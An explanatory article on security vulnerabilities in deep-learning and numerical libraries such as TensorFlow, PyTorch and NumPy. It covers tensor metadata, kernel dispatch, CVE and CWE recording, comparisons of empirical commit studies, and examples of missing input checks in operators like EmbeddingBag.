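# Security vulnerabilities in deep-learning and numerical libraries, and how they differ from those of ordinary software

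## How machine-learning libraries are built and how security flaws are recorded

Machine-learning (ML) libraries do the arithmetic behind most machine learning. They include deep-learning frameworks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which supply the parts for building, training and running neural networks, and numerical libraries, such as NumPy and SciPy, which supply general computation on arrays of numbers. Programmers call both from Python, but compiled code does most of the computation. That code has the flaws of any large C or C++ program, such as reads past the end of a block of memory. It also has a problem particular to these libraries, because each array comes with a short description that several layers of code in different languages must interpret in the same way.

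### The layers and the languages

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) divides a deep-learning application into three layers. The top layer is the application's own logic and its trained model, and the middle layer is the framework. The bottom layer consists of components that the framework's developers mostly took from elsewhere, including image and audio decoders, array libraries and formats for storing models. Application developers rarely look below the top layer, but a flaw in a lower layer still affects their program.

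The big frameworks contain more C and C++ than Python. As of January 2023, TensorFlow had about 2.26 million lines of C and C++ against 0.69 million of Python, and PyTorch had 1.21 million against 0.78 million, according to *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) explains that Python alone is too slow for training and running large networks, so the libraries do their computing in kernels, which are compiled routines that each carry out one operation on one kind of device. Developers write kernels in C++ for ordinary processors (CPUs) and in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs).

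C and C++ are fast partly because they leave memory management to the programmer, who requests a block, calculates addresses inside it and releases it. Python checks every list index and releases unused objects automatically, but C++ by default does neither for a raw pointer, which is a memory address. *PyTorch internals*, a 2019 guide by a core PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang, warns newcomers about older kernels in which programmers had to keep reference counts by hand. A reference count is the number of parts of a program that still use an object. If the count is too low, the program releases memory that it still needs, and if it is too high, the program never releases the memory. Reference counts also matter when PyTorch uses a NumPy array's memory instead of copying it. The conversion code reproduced in Perone's *PyTorch* first raises Python's count for the array, so that Python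 doesn't release the array while PyTorch is using it.

The bundled building blocks add code that the framework's developers did not write. Xiao and colleagues counted 97 Python modules on which TensorFlow 1.2.1 depended, 48 modules for Torch (PyTorch's predecessor) and 137 libraries for Caffe, an early framework now little used. It is sensible to reuse existing code for decoding images and sound files or for fast matrix arithmetic, but decoders handle files that may come from strangers. The team listed fifteen flaws with public identifiers, all of them in dependencies and eleven in the image library OpenCV. One was in NumPy, where a loop in the padding function could run forever and hang a sound-classification program built on TensorFlow. These flaws show that a framework's users are also exposed to flaws in its dependencies. They are a poor guide to where flaws are most common, because they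 come from one team's search and image decoders are easy to test automatically.

### What a tensor carries

Both kinds of library work on tensors. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and it consists of the numbers themselves plus metadata that describes them. The metadata include:

- the shape, which is the size along each dimension (a table of 3 rows and 4 columns has shape 3 × 4);
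- the rank, which is the number of dimensions;
- the dtype, which is the number type of the elements, for instance 32-bit integer;
- the device that holds the data, such as the CPU's memory or a particular GPU;
- the layout, which distinguishes an ordinary dense tensor from, say, a sparse one that stores only its non-zero entries;
- the strides and the offset, which say where in memory each element lies.

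Strides need a little explanation. Memory is a single long row of cells, so the library has to turn a position such as "row 1, column 0" into a place in that row. It multiplies each index by the stride for its dimension and adds up the results, starting from the offset:

$$\text{position} = \text{offset} + i_1 s_1 + i_2 s_2 + \dots + i_n s_n$$

ezyang's example is a 2 × 2 tensor with strides 2 and 1 and offset 0. The element at row 1, column 0 lies at 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, the third cell when counting starts at zero. The scheme allows cheap views: to take the first column, PyTorch copies nothing and creates a new tensor with a stride of 2 over the same storage. Several tensors can therefore share one block of memory, each with its own account of what the block contains. NumPy arrays carry shape and strides too, but, as Perone points out, NumPy counts strides in bytes and PyTorch in elements,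 so the conversion code has to divide by the element size.

The formula gives an answer for any inputs, so the code has to check that the tensor stays within its storage. If no stride is negative, the furthest element of a tensor with sizes $d_1, \dots, d_n$ lies at offset + $(d_1-1)s_1 + \dots + (d_n-1)s_n$, which must be smaller than the number of elements in the storage.

### One call from Python to the kernel

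Red Hat's walk-through traces a call to `torch.logaddexp`, a PyTorch function that takes two tensors $x$ and $y$ and computes $\log(e^{x_i} + e^{y_i})$ for each pair of elements. More than twenty C++ function calls can happen between the Python call and the arithmetic.

The call first enters a binding, which is C++ code that PyTorch's build system generates from a central list of operators, the computations that the library offers. The binding checks that each argument is of the expected type, here a tensor, and converts the Python objects into C++ ones. Later code is responsible for checking that the shapes are compatible. The binding also releases Python's global lock so that other Python threads can run during the computation.

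The dispatcher then looks at the inputs and picks the code to run, which ezyang (2020), in *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*, called at first glance "just a glorified if statement". *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) explains how it chooses. PyTorch keeps a table that maps each pair of operator and dispatch key to a kernel. Every tensor carries a set of keys, such as CPU, CUDA or Autograd. The dispatcher combines the inputs' keys with any that the surrounding program has switched on, drops those already handled, and runs the kernel for the remaining key with the highest priority. Some kernels do no arithmetic but change the call and pass it on. Autocast, for example, converts the inputs of a matrix multiplication to 16-bit numbers, so a kernel may receive a different dtype from the one the caller supplied.

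If either input needs a gradient (the derivative that training uses to adjust a network), the call passes through PyTorch's autograd code, which records what the backward pass will need and sends the call back to the dispatcher. A wrapper for the chosen device then prepares the output tensor, and the kernel runs, using a macro to select the version of the loop that fits the dtype. The path for GPU tensors is nearly the same, but the last few calls lead to a CUDA kernel.

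The dispatcher uses a tensor's device and layout, and sometimes its dtype, to choose a kernel. The kernel uses the dtype to determine the size of each element, and the shape, rank and strides to compute addresses. A wrong device therefore usually leads to the wrong routine or an error message, whereas a wrong shape can make the kernel access the wrong memory. ezyang told kernel authors to begin by checking the dimensions of the inputs, and added, "Don't skimp on it!" The tensor accessor, the usual tool for reading elements, checks rank and dtype once, and after that "every access is unchecked". Skipping further checks is reasonable in a loop over millions of elements, provided that the indices are right.

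PyTorch's developers have tried to make the checks harder to forget. In their structured kernels, a kernel's author writes one function to work out the output's shape and dtype and another to do the computation. PyTorch's *Structured kernels and meta tensors* (2021) reported that 187 of 508 eligible operators had moved to the new form, and that 971 others did not obviously fit it. By 2026 Red Hat was describing the structured form as common.

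The boundary between languages is a weak point. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rise From The Ashes* that the front end (the Python layer) often states a rule about valid tensors, and that programmers of the back end (the compiled code) may assume it has already been checked. Their example is PyTorch's EmbeddingBag, which looks up rows of a table in groups and combines each group. Its Python interface ties the permitted rank of the offsets argument, which marks where each group starts, to the rank of the main input. The C++ code did not enforce this rule, so a mismatched pair of tensors could get through, and the fix was an explicit check in C++. A check in Python alone would not have been enough, because C++ programs can call PyTorch's C++ interface directly.

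### Bugs, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A weakness is a type of mistake, or a condition in the code, that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities", in the words of MITRE's *About CWE*. MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that gives each type of weakness a number. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require that someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means that they can read what they should not, change what they should not, or stop the program from serving others.

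The term "vulnerability" is also used more loosely. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects many definitions, and one of them covers any software error that causes unintended behaviour. The difference matters for ML libraries. A kernel that crashes on a malformed tensor has a bug, but it has a vulnerability in the stricter sense only if an outsider could supply that tensor, and the projects disagree about when that is possible.

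The flaw types below recur throughout the literature on these libraries.

| Flaw type | CWE number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 125 (read), 787 (write) | The program reads or writes memory outside the area that belongs to the data. |
| Null-pointer dereference | 476 | The program follows a pointer that holds no valid address, and normally crashes. |
| Use after free | 416 | The program goes on using a block of memory after releasing it, when the block may already hold something else. |
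| Memory leak | 401 | The program fails to release memory that it no longer needs, so its consumption keeps growing. |
| Integer overflow | 190 | A calculation gives a number too large for its integer type, and the program continues with a wrong value, often a small or negative one. |
| Race condition | 362 | The result depends on which of two threads or processes happens to reach shared data first. |
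| Unsafe deserialization | 502 | The program rebuilds objects from an untrusted file or message in a way that can make it run code. |

Denial of service means making a program crash, hang or run out of resources so that others cannot use it. The table omits it because it is an effect that most of the listed flaws can produce. Xiao and colleagues found it was the most common threat among the flaws they studied. In its rules, the CVE Program advises against treating a plain flood of requests as a vulnerability, though the lack of a common defence against such a flood may count as one (CWE-770, unbounded resource allocation).

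### From a report to a public record

The CVE system gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. MITRE maintains it with US government sponsorship. The finder reports the flaw, usually to the project, whose developers repair it and publish an advisory. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue identifiers, reserves one and publishes the record, often with a CWE type and a severity score. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies the record and may "enrich" it with a CWE type, a score and a list of affected products. According to NVD, an entry can also be marked as rejected, or as disputed if the vendor contests it.

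A PyTorch flaw from 2025 shows the steps. Ji'an Zhou found that `torch.load`, the function that opens saved models, could execute commands hidden in a file even when the user had set `weights_only=True`, an option that people chose for safety. GitHub, acting as the CNA, reserved the number CVE-2025-32434 on 8 April. The open-source vulnerability database OSV (2025) records that the advisory came out on 18 April. The official entry, the CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025), followed half an hour later and lists 2.6.0 as the repaired version. GitHub classified the flaw as CWE-502 and scored it 9.3 out of 10. Within twenty minutes the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added its own assessment that there was no known exploitation, but that an attack could be automated and would give total control.

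The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a list of ratings into a number between 0 and 10. GitHub rated this flaw as reachable over a network, easy to attack and requiring no privileges or user action, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating for user action fits a service that loads uploaded models automatically better than a researcher who downloads a model and opens it by hand. Scores also vary with the version of the formula. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists GitHub's score of 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0 and has no version 4.0 score from NIST. The change history at OpenCVE (2025) lists a second score, 9.8 under version 3.1, from 28 May. A study that averages severities has to choose between the two.

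Since April 2026, NVD has given fewer records this second look. After submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only priority records, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses. It also stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA had already given one. Submissions have remained high, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed that mark by mid-November. Many recent records of flaws in ML libraries will therefore have only the CNA's CWE type and score, while older records often have NVD's assessment as well.

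The CVE Program's rules advise counting an integer overflow and the buffer overflow it causes (a write past the end of a block of memory) as one vulnerability. A tally by CWE type may then show only one of the two, depending on which label the CNA picked. Some CNAs have also put several independent flaws under one CVE number. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the Board planned in September to require a separate number for each vulnerability, which the rules had only recommended. Rule changes do not apply to existing records, so older records that combine flaws will remain in the data that researchers count.

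## What the studies of commits and CVE records counted

A CVE record exists only if someone reported a flaw and a numbering authority accepted the report. Many flaws are fixed without one. For example, a developer may notice that a kernel reads past the end of an array and add a check, leaving only a commit, which is a recorded change to the code with a short message. To count such repairs, researchers search the commit history and judge which changes removed a security flaw. They call these changes vulnerability-fixing commits, with or without a CVE.

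The earliest counts relied on CVE records alone. Xiao and colleagues found several dozen flaws, largely by fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures), and in 2017 they listed the fifteen that had CVE numbers. Filus and Domańska (2023), in *Software Vulnerabilities in TensorFlow-Based Deep Learning Applications*, studied only TensorFlow. According to Lai and colleagues, that study covered 104 CVE records about memory operations, which fell into only six CWE types. Two larger studies also examined commits.

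### Two large samples

Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, took seven libraries: TensorFlow, PyTorch, NumPy, SciPy, scikit-learn (classical machine learning), pandas (tables of data) and mlpack (a machine-learning library in C++). They considered every commit on each project's main branch up to 1 September 2021 and searched the titles and messages for words that developers use when they fix security problems. The search returned 5,609 candidates. Two of the authors then read them. A commit counted if it mentioned a CVE number. Otherwise they looked at the message, the code change and any linked discussion, and a newly added check for a null pointer could be the deciding sign. They kept 683, about one in eight, and sorted them into six groups:

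- memory management, 226 flaws (33%), mostly leaks, with some null-pointer dereferences, infinite loops and uses after free;
- numeric, 198 (28.9%), mostly integer overflows;
- buffer, 96 (14%), meaning out-of-bounds reads and writes;
- resource, 54 (7.9%), meaning use of something that the program never initialised;
- concurrency, 47 (6.8%), meaning races and deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever;
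- other types, 62 (9%).

The team also recorded what each flaw did. In 208 cases the program consumed too much memory or another resource, and in 178 it ended in a segmentation fault, meaning the operating system stopped it for trying to access memory in a way that wasn't allowed. Another 139 ended in other crashes and 152 in wrong or unexpected results. None of the categories covers stolen data or an attacker's code running on the machine. The team did not score severity, so a small leak and a writable buffer overflow each count as one.

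Lai and colleagues collected 443 CVE records from NVD for five projects: TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and OpenCV. Of the records, 407 were for TensorFlow, 35 for OpenCV and one for PyTorch. They also searched the projects' merged pull requests (proposed changes that developers had accepted) on GitHub up to 10 January 2023. To choose search terms, they combined two earlier keyword lists, tested the combined list on TensorFlow's own security advisories, added terms for the advisories it missed, and removed terms that returned too many irrelevant results. The search found 3,164 pull requests with 6,753 commits.

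Two authors independently labelled the material on seven points, including the CWE type, the root cause and whether the change fixed a vulnerability. Their agreement, measured by the kappa coefficient, was 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This high agreement shows that they understood the categories in the same way, but not that an outsider could exploit the flaws.

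The final set has 3,049 flaws: 2,154 in TensorFlow, 563 in OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras. The team matched them to 72 CWE types, but about 9% fitted none, and it added types of its own for things such as tensors, algorithm parameters and hardware. The six most common types were:

| Type | Share of the 3,049 flaws |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong validation of algorithm parameters (added by the team) | 9.65% |
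| Missing or wrong validation of tensor rank (added by the team) | 8.34% |
| Missing or wrong validation of tensor size (added by the team) | 5.90% |
| Memory leak | 5.48% |
| Operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer | 5.10% |
| Integer overflow | 4.55% |

CWE groups its types under broad headings called pillars. In their text, Lai and colleagues attribute 950 flaws to poor control of resources, 418 to wrong calculation and 112 to poor control of the order of execution. A table gives the same three pillars the ratios 33/418, 6/13 and 9/94, which are easy to mistake for flaw counts. The first number in each ratio seems to be the number of CWE types the team observed, and the second is probably the number the catalogue holds under that pillar. The figure 418 appears under calculation in the text but under resource control in the table, so one of the two may be a copying error. The pillar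 totals are not reliable enough to quote without checking them against the team's released data.

### The split between libraries

The samples of Harzevili and colleagues and of Lai and colleagues seem to differ in which flaws are most common, but most of the difference disappears when the Harzevili tables are read library by library. Leaks make up 19% of the flaws in the Harzevili sample and about 5% in the Lai sample.

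| Library | Candidate commits | Flaws | Memory leaks | Integer overflows | Missing checks on tensors or arrays | Improper memory management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 1,197 | 250 | 6 | 63 | 42 | 3 |
| PyTorch | 563 | 75 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| NumPy | 1,198 | 149 | 64 | 13 | 14 | 57 |
| SciPy | 793 | 42 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| mlpack | 664 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| pandas | 869 | 84 | 5 | 34 | 1 | 3 |
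| scikit-learn | 325 | 37 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| All seven | 5,609 | 683 | 133 | 145 | 73 | 112 |

(The leak and overflow columns give the type of flaw and the last two columns give its root cause, so one flaw can appear in both halves.)

NumPy, SciPy and mlpack account for 112 of the 133 leaks. Nearly half of the flaws in those three libraries are leaks, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the other four. Integer overflow makes up about a quarter of the flaws in both TensorFlow and PyTorch and 9% of those in NumPy. The share is highest in pandas, at 40%. Nine of the pandas flaws came from dates that don't fit into the library's nanosecond timestamps. TensorFlow also had 39 of the 47 concurrency flaws. In the two deep-learning frameworks, numeric flaws are the most common, at 97 of 325, compared with 65 for memory management.

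The order of the two biggest groups therefore depends on which libraries are included. Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2022) posted an earlier version of the paper under the same title. It covered 596 flaws in five libraries, including 184 numeric flaws and 179 memory flaws. The team then added SciPy and mlpack, which had 54 memory flaws and 14 numeric ones, and memory became the larger group.

Harzevili and colleagues name missing checks on tensor and array properties as the most frequent root cause, but this is false for the seven libraries together. The totals in their tables are 73 flaws for missing checks, 74 for invalid memory access and 112 for improper memory management. The claim is true of the two deep-learning frameworks, where missing checks caused 56 flaws, invalid memory access 44 and improper memory management 4. It is also true within the "data type" group of causes, which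 is the largest group, with 215 flaws. The causes also overlap, because an unchecked shape often leads to an invalid memory access, and a labeller has to choose one.

The repairs differ in the same way. In TensorFlow, 78 of the 250 repairs added a check and 7 changed how the code manages memory. In NumPy, 30 of the 149 repairs added a check and 58 changed memory management. On this evidence, a tool that looks for missing checks would suit TensorFlow better than NumPy.

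This also explains much of why missing validation ranks first and leaks fourth in the study by Lai and colleagues. TensorFlow supplied 71% of their sample, which includes neither NumPy nor SciPy. Flaws in resource control were the most common in every framework, but calculation errors made up a sizeable share only in TensorFlow. Keras had a large share of badly handled exceptional conditions, though this finding is based on 45 flaws.

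Part of the split is surely real, because much of NumPy is C code in which programmers keep reference counts by hand and can easily forget to update one. But part of it may come from how developers describe their fixes. People who fix a leak tend to call it a leak, a word on every security keyword list, whereas the fix for a missing shape check can appear in the commit history under almost any description.

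### What a keyword search finds and misses

Both studies counted flaws in TensorFlow and PyTorch. Harzevili and colleagues found 250 in TensorFlow and 75 in PyTorch, while Lai and colleagues found 2,154 and 217. The later study covered sixteen more months, during which TensorFlow published many CVEs, but that can't explain a ninefold difference in the TensorFlow counts.

The breadth of the search explains more. Lai and colleagues searched for words such as "crash", "abort", "fatal", "overflow", "validation" and "permission", which appear in many ordinary bug fixes. If each CVE record and each pull request counts as one candidate, they had at most 3,607 candidates and kept about 85%. Harzevili and colleagues kept 12% of theirs. The difference suggests that Lai and colleagues also defined vulnerabilities more broadly.

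Lai and colleagues report 82.39% accuracy for their method on GitHub material and 99.03% precision on TensorFlow's advisories. The precision figure is weak evidence because they had used those same advisories to tune the search terms. It is also little evidence of how well the method works on Caffe or Keras, whose developers published no advisories and may have used other words. They accept that they may have missed serious flaws. They also complain that many patches describe only a symptom, not the cause or the repair method, which makes a patch hard to classify even when the search finds it.

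A narrower study suggests how much a general search can miss. *Checker Bug Detection and Repair in Deep Learning Libraries* (2024) covers only mistakes in the code that validates inputs. Its keyword list was built by snowballing, in which the fixes already found supply new search terms. The search returned 1,045 PyTorch commits and 1,373 TensorFlow commits, which yielded 221 checker bugs in PyTorch and 306 in TensorFlow. Harzevili and colleagues had attributed 14 flaws in PyTorch and 42 in TensorFlow to missing checks on tensors or arrays. The two studies use different definitions and dates, and not every checker bug is a security flaw. Still, PyTorch had a third as many as TensorFlow in the older count and nearly three quarters as many in the newer one. TensorFlow's lead in the older count may be partly due to its developers' habit of using security terms.

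Existing bug collections rarely cover deep-learning frameworks, so Yang and colleagues searched PyTorch's pull requests for the word "tensor", using no security terms, and picked 40 fixes by hand. They chose ten for each of four types, so the collection is useful as a set of examples but can't show which type is common. Searches of this kind also can't find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

Counts and rankings also depend partly on how researchers define their categories and how finely they divide them. Harzevili and colleagues changed some of their categories between the two versions of their paper. The resource group shrank from 66 flaws to 54 even though the sample grew from five libraries to seven, because the earlier version had also put input validation and unclosed files there. In 2022 the most common data-type error was "numerical precision error", with 94 flaws, followed by problems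 with tensor properties, with 73. In 2023 the team split numerical precision error into narrower causes, and missing checks on tensors ranked first.

It is a little unclear whether the figure of 683 counts vulnerabilities or commits. One flaw can take several commits to repair, and the team explained in 2022 that it had grouped such commits together. But the 2023 paper refers both to 683 unique vulnerabilities and to 683 commits, and the project's data page describes the sample as "683 vulnerable related commits".

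### Whether a repaired leak or crash is a security flaw

Only 36 of the 683 flaws had a CVE, and all 36 were in TensorFlow. To find them, the team searched the commit messages for the CVE numbers that NVD listed for each project. It concluded in 2022 that PyTorch, scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy had no CVEs. This was wrong for NumPy, because Xiao and colleagues had already listed CVE-2017-12852, the endless loop in the padding function. But a few more records would not change the broad picture. About 95% of the sample consists of changes that two researchers judged to be security fixes from the text and the code, and that no numbering authority had assessed.

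Some of these judgements are generous. The numeric group includes 30 cases of insufficient precision, where a result is less exact than it should be. The sample of Lai and colleagues includes a Keras change that prevents a division by zero when a layer normalises its data, and a TensorFlow change that stops the program from setting up a GPU tracing tool on a machine with no GPU. Both repairs were worthwhile, but it is hard to see how an attacker could exploit either problem, as the CVE Program's rules require.

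The harm a leak or crash causes depends on where the library runs. If a script leaks memory and then ends, the operating system takes the memory back, so the leak does little harm. If a server leaks a little memory each time it handles a stranger's request, the stranger can send requests until the server runs out. The commit doesn't record how people use the library, so a labeller can't tell from the history which case applies.

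The choice of what to count affects the totals considerably. Without leaks, NumPy would drop from 149 flaws to 85, SciPy from 42 to 20 and mlpack from 46 to 20, while TensorFlow would lose only 6 of its 250. Counting only CVEs would have put PyTorch at zero in 2021, although the same search found 12 buffer errors in it. PyTorch has since acquired CVE records, and Debian, a Linux distribution whose maintainers track flaws in the software they package, lists several from 2024 and 2025, including an out-of-bounds read. Debian marks a number of them "no DSA", meaning it has issued no security advisory of its own, so even a CVE doesn't settle how seriously others take a flaw.

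The 683 and the 3,049 are best read as counts of security-relevant repairs. They are good evidence of which mistakes developers make and how they fix them, but much weaker evidence of how many ways a library can be attacked. The totals shouldn't be used to rank libraries by safety.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Both large samples are now several years old. Newer counts mostly cover a higher layer of software, the programs that train, serve and connect large language models (LLMs), where the mix of vulnerabilities is different. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found 99 CWE types in GitHub security advisories for LLM packages. The most common were code injection (24 occurrences), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22). According to *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), the CWE mix in the wider LLM ecosystem resembles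 that of conventional software, with flaws in file paths, web requests and resource limits prominent.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected public flaws disclosed since January 2024 in what they call AI infrastructure, the reusable software for building and running AI systems. They merged duplicates by hand and removed unrelated entries, which reduced 597 source records to 251 flaws in 18 projects. Adding up advisories from several databases could thus count many flaws twice. The largest recurring pattern was resource exhaustion through a serving interface, with 16 flaws in four projects, followed by ways around access control (13 flaws), requests that an attacker makes a server send on their behalf (11) and unsafe loading of models (9).

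The older pattern still appears when a study counts the frameworks separately. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), nine training frameworks account for 67 CVEs, or 12.7% of the total, and these mainly involve memory corruption and poor resource management. The commit studies found the same broad types of flaw, but these counts can't confirm those studies' finer rankings.

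Other recent totals combine vulnerabilities in the libraries with those in the software around them. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, studied 854 repositories and found denial of service and buffer overflow most often. In a later study of 854 repositories, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) added improper input validation to the list and again put TensorFlow, OpenCV and NumPy among the most affected. However, the dependencies they hold responsible include the Linux kernel and the text editor vim, so the frequencies cover far more than array code.

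In *An Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities and Weaknesses in Machine Learning Libraries* (2025), Dias and Cordeiro ran two of GitHub's automatic tools on 273 repositories instead of relying on manual reading. CodeQL, which searches source code for patterns of known weaknesses, flagged 606 problems. Dependabot, which compares a project's dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities, flagged 4,789. Dias and Cordeiro warn that Dependabot's count may overstate the risk, because a project may never call the vulnerable part of a dependency. They also did not check whether CodeQL's findings were correct.

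Their breakdown by weakness type needs even more caution. Dias and Cordeiro linked each finding both to its own CWE type and to related entries in the catalogue, so one flaw can add to many totals. Nine types that concern Struts, a Java web framework, each occur exactly 553 times in a sample of Python libraries. The identical totals look more like a product of the linking, though Dias and Cordeiro suggest that some libraries may inherit flaws from systems built on Struts. Incorrect calculation heads their list of pillars with 1,697 occurrences, but the same linking produced that count, so it doesn't independently support the commit studies' findings on numeric flaws.

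A single project can also strongly affect yearly counts. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), reported flaws peak in 2021, with 102 of low severity, and the researchers attribute the jump mainly to TensorFlow. Over the whole period, medium-severity flaws are the largest group, at 47.75%, and only 4.5% are critical. A fall after such a peak could mean that the code had improved, or only that fewer people were looking for or reporting flaws in one framework.

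## Missing checks on the shape and values of inputs

The most characteristic security flaw in the commit histories of deep-learning frameworks is a missing input check. For example, a kernel may rely on a tensor having two dimensions, two tensors having the same length or a window size being positive, when no earlier layer has checked this. Ordinary programs contain this mistake too, but kernels are especially prone to it because they take several tensors at once, calculate addresses from the tensors' metadata and skip checks inside their loops to save time.

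### From an unchecked fact to a bad address

Suppose a kernel looks up rows in a table with $R$ rows and $D$ columns, stored one row after another. Row $r$ starts at element $r \times D$, so $r$ is valid only if $0 \le r < R$. Without this check, any other $r$ gives an address outside the table. If the process isn't allowed to use the memory at that address, the result is a segmentation fault. If the address lies inside another object in the same process, a read returns unrelated data, which may end up in the result. A write damages the other object, and the program may crash much later, somewhere else, or never.

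A wrong shape can cause an invalid memory access even when every value in the tensors is harmless. For example, a kernel might add two tensors element by element, looping over the length of the first. If the second is shorter, the last iterations read past its end. If the second is empty, the library may have allocated no memory for it, so its data pointer is null and dereferencing it normally crashes the program.

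The settings of an algorithm, which the literature calls its parameters, need checks as well. A pooling layer slides a window of size $k$ along an input of length $n$ in steps of $s$, and summarises what the window covers each time. It produces this many outputs:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The formula only makes sense if $s$ is positive and the window fits inside the input. With a step of zero the program divides by zero, and with too long a window it may calculate a size of zero or less and then try to reserve that much memory. (Sizes can also go wrong because a product is too large for its integer type.)

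The layers above the kernel catch few invalid shapes or values on their own. PyTorch's binding checks that an argument is a tensor, but the C++ type for a tensor is the same whatever its rank, so the compiler can't catch a wrong rank. Many shape rules relate two or three arguments to each other or depend on an option the caller sets, and developers have to write them out for each operator.

### EmbeddingBag

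A single operator can need many such facts to hold, as with PyTorch's EmbeddingBag. Programs that process text or recommend products often give every word or item a number and keep a table with one row of learned values for each number. EmbeddingBag takes groups of these numbers, called bags, looks up their rows and returns the sum, mean or maximum for each bag.

PyTorch's *EmbeddingBag* documentation describes two ways to group indices into bags. If the input has two dimensions, B × N, it holds B bags of N indices each, and the caller must leave out the `offsets` argument. If the input has one dimension, it holds all the bags end to end, and `offsets` must be a one-dimensional tensor with the position where each bag starts. In the documentation's example, eight indices with offsets 0 and 4 make two bags of four.

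The kernel therefore makes two jumps, from an offset to a stretch of indices, and from each index to a row of the table. For both to land in the right place, at least these things must be true:

- `offsets` has the rank that goes with the rank of the input;
- each offset points inside the input, or exactly at its end;
- each index is the number of an existing row;
- the table itself has two dimensions, so that "row" means something.

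The 2023 issue that Yang and colleagues cite for this case describes a "silent crash" when a user called the underlying operator directly instead of through the Python class. Because the C++ code did not enforce the rule on rank, it treated a mismatched `offsets` tensor as a plain list of starting positions. The boundaries between bags then did not match what the caller intended, and any position or row number that the kernel computed from them could lie outside the memory it should use. Yang and colleagues list out-of-bounds access, use of invalid memory and crashes in rare configurations as possible results. With the explicit check, the C++ code rejects mismatched tensors.

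Developers had already added the other checks one at a time, mostly after a user reported a failure. PyTorch's *FIX Validates that weights are 2d in embedding* made the simpler embedding operator require a two-dimensional table. *EmbeddingBag segfault for out-of-bounds idx* then added checks on the indices, and soulitzer's *Add check that embedding_bag's weight is 2D* later applied the two-dimensional rule to EmbeddingBag. The two operators do nearly the same job, so the first fix could have prompted someone to look at the second operator, but apparently nobody did.

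Checking the indices is harder than checking the rank. Rank is metadata, which the kernel can check once per call in almost no time. The indices are data, so the program has to read every one to check them, and on a GPU the check has to run inside the kernel or wait for the data to be copied back to the CPU. Before PyTorch's *nn.EmbeddingBag bound check*, an index to a nonexistent row on a GPU either went through unnoticed or caused an invalid memory access. The developer who added the check expected that it "will probably slow things down" and still had to measure by how much. Slowdown is the usual argument for leaving such checks out, and it has some force for values but very little for shapes.

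As far as the public description shows, one EmbeddingBag crash needed no malformed input, so checking the caller's tensors would not have prevented it. An option called `include_last_offset` lets the caller add an element to `offsets` that marks where the last bag ends. One of the CPU routines treated this marker as the start of another bag, and so assigned part of the input to an output row that did not exist. The CUDA code already ignored the marker, and PyTorch's *fix segfault for EmbeddingBag on CPU slow path when include_last_offset is true* made the CPU routine do the same.

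### Examples from TensorFlow's advisories

TensorFlow published many advisories for flaws of this kind in 2021. Two of them concern `SparseFillEmptyRows`, an operator that puts a default value into each empty row of a sparse tensor. TensorFlow stores a sparse tensor as three ordinary tensors: the positions of the non-zero entries, their values, and the shape of the full tensor. These three must agree, but their types don't guarantee this.

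The earlier advisory, which appears in SUSE's *CVE-2021-29565*, concerns the kernel. The code used the tensor holding the full shape without checking that it was not empty, so an empty one caused a null-pointer dereference. A TODO comment where the validation should have been shows that the developers knew something was missing. The repaired kernel requires the positions to form a matrix, the values to form a vector and the default value to be a single number, and rejects an empty full shape with an error message.

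TensorFlow's developers fixed the kernel in version 2.5.0 but had to fix the same operator again one release later. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-37676* (2021), the operator's shape-inference code, which works out the shape of the output before the kernel runs, did not check for empty input tensors either. The kernel's new check did not cover this code, so the program could bind a C++ reference to a null pointer. This is undefined behaviour, meaning that the language makes no promise about what the program does afterwards. The fix makes the shape-inference code check that the inputs are not empty before it reads from them.

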